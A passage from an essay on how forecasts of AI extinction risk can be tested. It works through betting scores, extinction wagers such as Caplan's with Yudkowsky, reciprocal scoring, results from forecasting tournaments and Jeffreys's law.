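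These arguments are weaker than they look. Someone who finds probabilities of one in a million and 2% equally plausible does best to report the average, about 1%, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. Reporting 1% isn't an exaggeration, because given what the person believes, about one cent is the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

The hundred million figure depends on F and G forecasting different events, so that chance variation in the events hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, they differ only where the true probability is below 1%. A Skeptic who bets F's probabilities against G's would typically reach 20 times the starting capital after about 120,000 questions, of which only about 1,200 would concern events that rare. If G assigns 1% to events that practically never happen, Skeptic can multiply the capital by 1/0.99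 after each non-event and reach the same total after 299 in a row. But this requires pooling many questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could detect the overestimate for AI extinction alone.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

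Hickman gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. *Foreign Policy* ran a headline the same day that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", and in February 2022 Al Jazeera ran one that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Skeptic could have scored at most 2.9 by betting against the 34%, so this one outcome is only weak evidence of how good the December forecast was. Nobody can calculate a score against the headlines, because they gave no probabilities. If "will not" meant a 1% chance of invasion, the score could be as high as 100, but if it meant 30%, the score could be at most 3.3.

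Hickman also thinks probabilities are useful because people can revise them as evidence arrives. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. The example is meant to show that people who are more surprised should revise more, but the first person's numbers are inconsistent. If they gave the attack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, their original estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, ten times what it was. This mistake can be seen only because Hickman gave specific numbers, which is a reason to state forecasts that way.

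Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This seems to me the most damaging objection. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two cases differently because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and their reasons for distrusting an estimate of 10% apply equally to an estimate of 0.01%.

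*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that understanding AI could make up for the lack of past cases, because years without a catastrophe fit optimistic and pessimistic theories about equally well. One commenter objected that aliens whose planet had never been hit could still predict what would happen if they saw a moon-sized rock heading for it. The author agreed, but answered that the aliens would share a theory of impacts, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about which theory applies and may even draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

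One quiet year is little evidence against a forecast that spreads the danger over a long period. If a 10% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, one quiet year multiplies Skeptic's capital by at most 1.0014. But some pessimists expect disaster soon. If a forecaster gives doom a 50% chance every year, Skeptic can double the capital with each quiet year and have 32 times the starting amount after five.

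### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast of catastrophe can also change the risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a paradox in which a high forecast can make a catastrophe less likely and a low one can make it more likely. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and they will act only if a trusted forecaster announces a risk of at least 10%. No announcement can be accurate, because any figure of 10% or more lowers the risk to 2% and any smaller figure leaves it at 20%.

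This happens because the governments respond all at once. If they respond gradually, so that each percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point from 20%, the forecaster can announce 13.3% and be right. But the forecaster then has to predict both how dangerous the technology is and how people will react to the forecast.

According to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, forecasters often misjudge how people will react. Its examples are Marx's prediction of bloody revolution, warnings that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug. Most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked to avert it. Afterwards, it is hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that worked. Anyone who announced a 95% chance of widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000 would have given Skeptic a score of up to 20, even if the announcement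 had persuaded companies to repair their software.

The forecaster might protest that the 95% applied only if nobody did anything. The game allows such conditional forecasts, and Skeptic gets the stake back if the condition isn't met. A forecast of what will happen "if nothing is done" therefore can't be settled once somebody does something. Skeptic's capital stays at 1, and the outcome neither confirms nor discredits the forecaster.

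With AI, it isn't clear what doing "nothing" would mean. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. Climate scientists can likewise estimate emissions without any policy. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable and reliable as a normal part of product development, because customers want products that follow instructions. A world in which AI becomes more capable but nobody works on controlling it is therefore unrealistic. A forecast that accounts for whatever people will actually do still makes sense, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. However, such a forecast doesn't show how much any particular policy would help, which a government needs to know.

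Comparing forecasts "with the policy" and "without the policy" doesn't solve this either, because governments may adopt a policy only when things are already going badly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of a steep carbon tax that could pass only after Florida was under water. The tax might seem useless even if it would have worked earlier. They suggest asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This is a better question for policymakers, but they acknowledge that no outcome can settle it.

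### A prepaid bet on the end of the world

Skeptic's money is imaginary, but some people have bet real money on AI extinction. A pessimist who wins such a bet can't collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, agreed that the optimist would pay first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date, and Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that everyone is living in a simulation.

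The terms imply a break-even probability of doom. Let d be the probability that such AI ends the world before the deadline, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. Yudkowsky gets $100 immediately and repays $200 about thirteen years later with probability 1 − d. A payment that far off is worth less today by a factor of (1 + r)¹³. The two sides balance when

100 = (1 − d) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³, so d = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

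At a real interest rate of zero, the break-even probability of doom by 2030 is 50%. At 2% it is about 35%, so Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the probability is higher than that, and Caplan should expect to gain if he thinks it is lower. At 5.5% it is zero, because $100 would double by 2030 without any bet. Caplan therefore described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

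The calculation doesn't show what Yudkowsky believed, because he had another motive for betting. He asked Caplan to mention in the announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to bring that about.

A pessimist could also get money up front from a loan, which likewise never has to be repaid if the world ends. At 2% real interest, someone who borrowed $100 in 2017 would owe about $129 in 2030, adjusted for inflation, instead of the $200 owed under the bet. So anyone who could borrow at that rate should have preferred the loan to the bet, however likely they thought doom was.

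*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan's second bet, made in 2026 with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. At 2% interest, the bet breaks even if the probability that the world ends before that date is about 46%. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation.

Caplan adds that no AI doomer he has met claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, although he thinks anyone who took such pessimism seriously would borrow. But lenders care about income and collateral, and someone who puts doom at 40% still has a 60% chance of having to repay. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which concerns an earlier bet, one participant could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise above 15%.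 Even so, $250 borrowed at 10% for four years would grow to only $366, less than the $500 Colbourn will owe Caplan. The comments also discuss the "signalling value" of such bets, which may be worth more to the bettors than the money.

The optimist also has to worry about default. Suppose Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay in a world that survived. At 2% interest, he should then have accepted the bet only if he put the chance of doom below 19%, rather than below 35%. The parties to an ordinary bet could require collateral. But a pessimist who locks away $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end, when the bet was meant to give him more. If Yudkowsky dies, the bet's terms make his heir responsible for the debt only after the heir inherits more than $200 of value from him.

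Real stakes don't raise the limit on what one outcome can show. If the world survives, Caplan will have $200, compared with $129 from an investment returning 2% a year. The ratio is 1.55, which is about 1/(1 − p) for a forecast p of 35%.

### Why market prices reveal little about extinction

A market on human extinction would combine the views of more people than a bet between two, but its prices would be much the same whether traders put the risk at 0.1% or 30%. A ticket that pays $1 after extinction is worthless to everyone, however likely extinction is. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2100 is worth about as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, since the holder could spend the money from either one only if humanity survived.

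Interest rates are more promising. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. But for the forecasts in dispute, the effect may be too small to notice. A 3% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly rate. A 10% risk over the next decade would add about one percentage point if everyone believed the forecast. Even a rise of that size would be ambiguous, because people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save.

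A trader who thinks the market is underestimating the danger could bet on rates rising. Even if the danger is real, this pays off only if other traders become alarmed early enough to leave time to spend the profits. *Not Even Wrong* objects that no market punishes a mispriced p(doom), but it is hard to see how one could.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasters can earn a reward before the deadline if the reward doesn't depend on whether the event happens. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong track records into separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which organisers can award as soon as both teams have answered, even on questions that no outcome will ever settle. The 2022 extinction tournament used this method for part of its bonuses.

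Thinking carefully about the question is meant to be the best way to predict careful forecasters, but that isn't guaranteed. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and that they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious research and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the research, and expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

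In a more general model, a forecaster with forecast f tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The number α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with others. Each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased indication of the truth, which becomes more precise with effort. It is then also their best guess of what the others will say, so they report it honestly. A larger prize makes them work harder.

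This argument depends on the forecasters being unbiased. If they all make the same error, they can agree closely and all collect the prize. Suppose one of them notices that the others are too high by an amount b. In this model, that person's best report is still too high by πb/(α + π). If the prize (π) matters three times as much to them as the truth (α), their report keeps three quarters of the error. Karger and colleagues answer that known bias shouldn't be a problem among forecasters with strong records. That is reasonable for elections, but no forecaster has a track record on extinction.

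They also worry about private information, because a forecaster who has found an obscure foreign article may ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. They propose using large teams to address this. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 members of a team miss it is only 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would need to keep team membership secret.

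Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions about Covid-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices that would resolve within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one group, the people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100. In another, the prize went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the organisers drew the winners by lot. The researchers measured each person's error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid to match the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people paid to match the superforecasters did somewhat worse than those paid for accuracy (−0.51 against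 −0.61) but still better than the control group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when useful information is available, but it doesn't show that the method works for extinction. Participants could look up recent temperatures or oil prices, and so could the panel they were trying to match. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is little comparable evidence about AI extinction, so more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth. They also point out that the 2022 tournament published its medians, and anyone guessing other forecasters' answers next time can start from those. The forecasts could then converge without anyone learning anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

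Forecasts about other people's judgments are also easy to misread as forecasts about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in November 2025, in the first report of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

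A predicted share of votes differs from a probability, because experts who give rapid progress different chances can predict the same share. Suppose one expert gives it a 10% chance, and expects 95% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it comes about and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people interpret the descriptions differently. The expected share is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. Another expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect every panelist to choose the rapid scenario if it comes about and none to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is again 23%, so readers can't use the published average to determine which of these views an expert holds.

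Readers pointed out the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Institute corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The experts' own probabilities are still unknown, because the survey question didn't ask for them, and some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. In 2030 the Institute will be able to check how well the experts predicted the panel's vote.

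## Testing a forecaster across many questions and against a rival

It will be decades before anyone can check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the people who make such forecasts usually make others, many of which resolve within a few years. In the betting game, all of these forecasts are rounds against the same Forecaster. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance and also answers fifty questions about AI over the next five years. If Skeptic turns 1 into 100 by betting on those fifty, that is strong evidence against the forecaster. But Skeptic would have the same 100 if the forecaster had put extinction at 1% or 40%, because that question is still open. The result bears on the 10% itself only if that forecast came from the same knowledge and judgment as the fifty answers.

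### Betting with a rival's probabilities

Skeptic has to choose bets somehow, and a convenient way is to borrow the probabilities of a rival who answered the same questions. If Forecaster gave probability p to what happened and the rival gave it q, Skeptic's score is the likelihood ratio q/p. After n questions the capital is

K = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (qₙ/pₙ),

and taking natural logarithms gives

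ln K = (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ) − (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ).

Each sum is a total logarithmic score, which is the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed. Comparing two forecasters by log score is therefore equivalent to running the betting game. If the rival leads by 3 points, its bets would have multiplied Skeptic's money by about 20, and if it leads by 4.6 points, by about 100. A lead on the Brier score does not translate directly into money in this way.

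The rival can also calculate beforehand how much to hope for, which *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* calls the bet's implied target. If the rival's q is right, a yes-or-no question adds q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) to ln K on average. If Forecaster gives 7.2% and the rival gives 25%, this is about 0.15, so the implied target is e^0.15, or about 1.16. Even a rival whose probabilities are exactly right would typically need about 20 such questions to reach a capital of 20.

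### Four AI results that surprised both groups

The 2022 extinction tournament provides data for such a bet. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts assigned to four AI results. Three were scores by language models on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The last column gives the score of a Skeptic who uses the experts' probabilities to bet against the superforecasters.

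| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Skeptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.30 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.16 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.74 |

The four scores multiply to about 65, which is "very strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale, but their average is about 2.9, which is "not worth more than a bare mention". The superforecasters lost 10.4 points in log scores and the experts lost 6.2, and e raised to the difference is again about 65.

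Whichever figure is right, it only compares the two groups. The experts did badly too, since they gave every one of these results a probability below 50%. If scores are multiplied in the same way, a Skeptic who had put 50% on each result would have made about 31 against the experts and about 2,000 against the superforecasters. The experts' implied target for the four bets together, which is what they could have hoped for if their own forecasts had been right, was only 1.5. They won far more than that because all four results happened, which they hadn't expected either.

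### Multiplying scores and averaging them

Multiplying scores is valid only if every bet was fair when Skeptic made it, given everything that had happened by then. This holds in the basic game because Forecaster announces a new probability before each outcome. But the tournament's participants gave all their forecasts in 2022, before any of the results. Nobody asked the superforecasters after the first surprise whether they still believed their other forecasts. They would presumably have raised them, since a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. The experts' lead on the remaining questions would then probably have shrunk.

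Suppose, as an extreme case, that four questions are really one question in different words, and that Forecaster says 10% and the rival 25%. If the event happens, each bet scores 2.5 and the product is 39. If it doesn't, each bet scores 0.83 and the product is 0.48. If Forecaster's 10% is correct, the expected product is 0.1 × 39 + 0.9 × 0.48, or about 4.3, so Skeptic could expect to quadruple the money just by counting one event four times. Averaging the four scores instead gives either 2.5 or 0.83, with an expected value of exactly 1.

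Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, prove the general rules for e-values, a class of statistics that includes betting scores. Multiplying is safe if the scores are independent, or if each one is fair given those before it. Averaging is safe however the results depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In betting terms, averaging means that Skeptic divides the starting capital into four equal stakes, puts one on each question and never reinvests the winnings. Ramdas and Wang also show that averaging is hard to improve on, because no other rule that treats all the scores alike and is safe under every kind of dependence can give a result that is both above 1 and higher than the average.

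Averaging is safe in this way, but it can't accumulate weak evidence. Twenty independent scores of 1.2 have a product of about 38 and an average of only 1.2.

The exact likelihood ratio for the four AI results depends on how probable each group considered all four together, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities. If both groups regarded the results as independent, the superforecasters gave the combination a 0.003% chance and the experts 0.2%, a ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. If both groups expected the results to go together as closely as their separate probabilities allow, the chances were 2.3% and 8.6%, and the ratio is only 3.7. It's possible, though far-fetched, that the superforecasters expected the results to go together this closely while the experts regarded them as independent. The superforecasters would then have given the combination 2.3% and the experts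 0.2%, and the same results would favour the superforecasters by more than ten to one.

The figure of 65 therefore depends on the tests being independent, which is hard to believe when they involve the same few language models. The average of 2.9 doesn't depend on independence, but a perfect forecaster could face an average of at least 2.9 in up to about a third of cases.

### Choosing the questions after the results

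Both figures are also valid only if someone chose these four questions before knowing how they would turn out. But the Institute highlighted them, out of 38 that had resolved, in its account of what forecasters got wrong.

To be free to pick any four of the 38 questions, Skeptic would have had to split the starting capital equally among all 73,815 possible sets of four. The account that bet on these four would have ended with 65/73,815 of the starting capital, less than a thousandth. The other accounts would also count, and some would include one or more of the AI questions. If Skeptic had scored exactly 1 on each of the other 34 questions, the total over all the accounts would be about 2.0, and the simple average over the 38 questions would be 1.2.

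This correction is arguably too harsh. Someone who cares about AI could have said in 2022 that they would look only at the AI tests. If the real choice was between about five subjects, a fair-minded Skeptic would have put a fifth of the capital on AI, and the product would have left Skeptic with at least 13. But nobody said this in advance, and a tester with other interests could have picked a subject that favoured the other side, such as green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, their medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01.

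Choosing which questions to count can also make a forecaster look better than they are, for instance when someone drops those that are awkward to resolve. The rules set in advance should therefore cover questions that become meaningless.

### The tournament's full record

The 38 questions were among 172 in the tournament and covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The experts had an advantage on AI, but not over the whole set. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

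Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, outperformed the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

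The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions without being good at recognising danger, which limits what we can learn about catastrophes from its record. For example, a rule that always predicts no change would also predict no extinction, and would be right every year until extinction occurred.

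The organisers had hoped to find out whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views on extinction, but so far they have found no sign of this. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions measure it imprecisely, so the tournament could easily have missed a real connection. For now, nobody can cite it as evidence that better forecasters share their view of these risks.

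More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A bet with the experts' probabilities will score 9 against the superforecasters if he has, and 0.92 if he hasn't.

### What a good record can carry over

In 2022, Karger and colleagues described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Short-range questions can substitute for long-range ones only if success at both depends on something they share. This could be general skill, such as care with evidence and a sense of how often one is wrong. The gap between the tournament's participants and the public suggests that such skill exists, but it may not transfer well to other kinds of questions.

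A newer test shows that forecasting accuracy can be uneven even within AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's answers to a survey about the year ahead. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. All 111 revenue ranges were for the same number, so the misses are closer to one shared mistake than to many separate ones. Still, the group was almost exactly right about a mathematics test and far off on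 revenue in the same industry and year, so good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of how far to trust the same people on extinction.

A forecaster's record on short-range questions can also be relevant to a long-range forecast when both depend on the same belief, such as how fast AI is improving. Suppose a forecaster arrives at 0.38% for extinction by multiplying a 3.8% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist by 2100 by a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. If surprising test results persuade the forecaster to raise the 3.8% to 38%, the extinction forecast rises to 3.8%. A second forecaster might reach the same 0.38% by multiplying a 38% chance of powerful AI by a 1% chance that it would kill everyone. Surprise about AI progress alone can't raise this forecast above 1%, because the chance of powerful AI can't exceed 100%. If both forecasters had given the same answers to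 the four AI questions, their records would be equally bad, but only the first would have reason to raise the extinction forecast tenfold.

Among the 421 people who answered that survey, those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected this later. But the two groups' average accuracy scores were almost the same, at −0.014 and 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. Epoch AI points out that some people expect a long wait because they doubt that benchmark scores reflect progress towards such machines, rather than because they expect low scores. Adding more benchmarks can't settle that dispute.

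The tournament had a similar weakness. On many of its short-term questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, even though they disagreed strongly about the catastrophes those questions were meant to give early signs of. If two people give the same probability, any bet against one does equally well against the other.

### Jeffreys's law

When two forecasters give different probabilities, Skeptic can make money from the disagreement. Jeffreys's law, named after Harold Jeffreys, who also devised the evidence scale, holds that two forecasters can't both keep predicting the same events well while giving very different probabilities. Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, trace what may be its first proof to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They also find that the law's strength depends on how one penalises errors. Of three levels of the law,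 they obtain the strongest for the logarithmic score and for squared error within fixed limits, but only the weakest for absolute error.

Vovk proves a version for the betting game that applies after any number of rounds. Forecasters A and B each give a positive probability to every possible outcome y. Call these probabilities A(y) and B(y), and measure how far the two forecasts overlap by

H = Σ √(A(y)B(y)),

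where the sum runs over all outcomes. Statisticians call H the Hellinger integral. The square root of a product is never more than the average of the two numbers, so H is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the forecasts are identical. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 against each forecaster. According to the theorem, Skeptic has a strategy that guarantees, whatever happens,

√(K_A × K_B) = 1/(H₁ × H₂ × … × Hₙ),

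where K_A and K_B are the capitals after n rounds and H₁ to Hₙ are the overlaps in each round.

The proof consists of giving the strategy. In every round, Skeptic bets as if the probability of y were

M(y) = √(A(y)B(y)) / H,

which is a compromise between the two forecasts. Dividing by H makes these probabilities add up to 1, so the bets are fair. If y happens, Skeptic scores M(y)/A(y) against A and M(y)/B(y) against B. The product of the two scores is

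M(y)² / (A(y)B(y)) = 1/H².

Whatever the outcome, the geometric mean of the two capitals (the square root of their product) grows by a factor of 1/H in that round. Multiplying these factors over all rounds gives the theorem.

Since 1/H is never below 1, the geometric mean of the two capitals can't fall. If it reaches 10, at least one capital must be 10 or more, so there is strong evidence against at least one forecaster.

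The number of questions this takes depends on how much the forecasts differ. In a later collaboration between people worried and unworried about AI, the worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the unworried group put it at 0.12%. For a question with these two forecasts, H is √(0.2 × 0.0012) + √(0.8 × 0.9988), or 0.909, and Skeptic's compromise forecast is 1.7%.

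| Outcome | Score against 20% | Score against 0.12% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.085 | 14.2 | 1.10 |
| It doesn't happen | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

One outcome raises the geometric mean by only about 10%, even though one forecast is more than 160 times the other. Skeptic therefore needs about 25 disagreements of this size to bring the mean from 1 to 10. If none of the 25 events happens, Skeptic ends with about 170 against the forecaster who kept saying 20% and 0.67 against the one who kept saying 0.12%. The tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% are much closer together, so Skeptic would need about 364 disagreements of that size.

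These numbers are what Skeptic can guarantee without knowing which forecaster is better. Skeptic can get there sooner by backing the better forecaster, but loses money if that choice is wrong. On the four AI questions, treated as yes-or-no questions with independent results, the compromise strategy would have guaranteed a rise of less than 10% in the geometric mean. Given the actual results, it would have ended with 8.8 against the superforecasters and only 0.14 against the experts.

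The law doesn't imply that the surviving forecaster is right. If the 20% and 0.12% forecasters each repeat their forecast on 100 questions and five of the events happen, Skeptic ends with more than 1,000 against each. The observed frequency of 5% lies between their forecasts and isn't close to either.

Vovk also proves a partial converse. If Skeptic has won a large sum against A, and B's forecasts were similar, then another Skeptic could have won a substantial sum against B. For example, suppose that A said 30% and B said 32% on each of 100 questions, and that Skeptic's capital against A reached 10,000. Another Skeptic then has a strategy that guarantees at least 90 against B. Results that discredit one of two forecasters who nearly agree will usually discredit the other, so an observer can't use them to decide which of the two to believe about 2100.

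An experimenter comparing two scientific theories can find one experiment on which they disagree and repeat it until Skeptic is rich. No one can repeat an AI catastrophe, but the theorem doesn't require the rounds to be alike. It requires 25 substantial disagreements, which can be about laws, products, accidents or anything else that resolves, as long as both forecasters state their probabilities before each outcome and take earlier outcomes into account. Forecasters may also agree on everything that will happen next year and disagree only about what follows. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) covers Jeffreys's law for forecasters who, at every step, give probabilities for the entire future sequence of events, not just the next one.

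Finding enough disagreements is easier with a regular survey than with a single tournament. The panel described in *Introducing LEAP* is to run for three years, and its experts already disagree widely about the speed of AI progress. AI systems may also serve as rivals. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Such a system can answer thousands of questions for little money, and Skeptic can use its probabilities to bet against any human who answers the same questions. But Skeptic can test two people's disagreement about extinction only if both of them keep answering.

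## Betting on changes in a long-range forecast

If a forecaster repeatedly estimates the probability of extinction by 2100, Skeptic can bet on the next estimate long before 2100. A trader who buys a contract for next summer's wheat can likewise sell it in winter if the price has gone up. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) designs a betting game for long-range forecasts on the same principle.

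### Buying at one forecast and selling at the next

For a single yes-or-no event, each round of the game has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p for the event.
2. Skeptic buys some number of tickets at price p, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. A negative number means selling tickets.
3. Forecaster announces a new probability p′, in light of whatever has happened since.
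4. Skeptic sells the tickets back at price p′ and gains p′ − p on each one.

Skeptic can then buy again at the new price. As before, capital starts at 1 and may not fall below 0. If the event is settled, the last price is $1 or $0.

In Vovk's general version, Forecaster gives a probability for every possible sequence of future observations, and each sequence has its own ticket. Thirty yes-or-no observations have more than a billion possible sequences, so Vovk also describes a version in which Forecaster looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, such as seven days in a daily weather forecast.

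A revision from p to p′ multiplies Skeptic's capital by p′/p if Skeptic has staked everything on the event, and by (1 − p′)/(1 − p) if Skeptic has staked everything against it.

| Revision | Everything on the event | Everything against it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 3.00 | 0.89 |
| 15% to 5% | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| 10% to 1% | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.80 | 0.20 |

Skeptic can triple the capital when a forecaster becomes more worried, but can earn only a little when a forecaster at 10% stops worrying. Bets on the event itself are lopsided in the same way. But a forecaster can revise many times, so betting on revisions can earn more than betting on the event. At a forecast of 5%, a bet on the event can multiply Skeptic's capital by at most 20. If the forecast instead goes from 5% to 15%, back to 5%, and so on for five changes, a Skeptic who guesses every change correctly multiplies the capital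 by almost 34.

This money comes entirely from Forecaster's changes of mind. It is evidence that the successive forecasts are inconsistent with each other, but it doesn't show whether 5% or 15% was closer to the truth, or whether both were far off.

### Why a coherent forecast has no expected drift

Skeptic's bets are fair only if Forecaster's current probability already accounts for everything Forecaster expects to learn. For example, the probability that two fair coins will both land heads is 25%. After the first toss, it will be either 50% or zero, with equal chances, which still averages to 25%. In general, today's forecast should equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by today's probability of each. A coherent forecaster's successive probabilities for one event are therefore a martingale, and so is the capital of anyone who trades tickets at those prices.

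A forecaster who says 5% today but expects to say 15% next month violates this rule, and should say 15% now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people's worries about AI. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of doom will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold. This is Ville's inequality for a Skeptic who buys tickets and holds them, since the tickets double in price when the forecast doubles. Someone whose probability of doom is 1% should give themselves less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the danger whether they are that confident they will never become worried.

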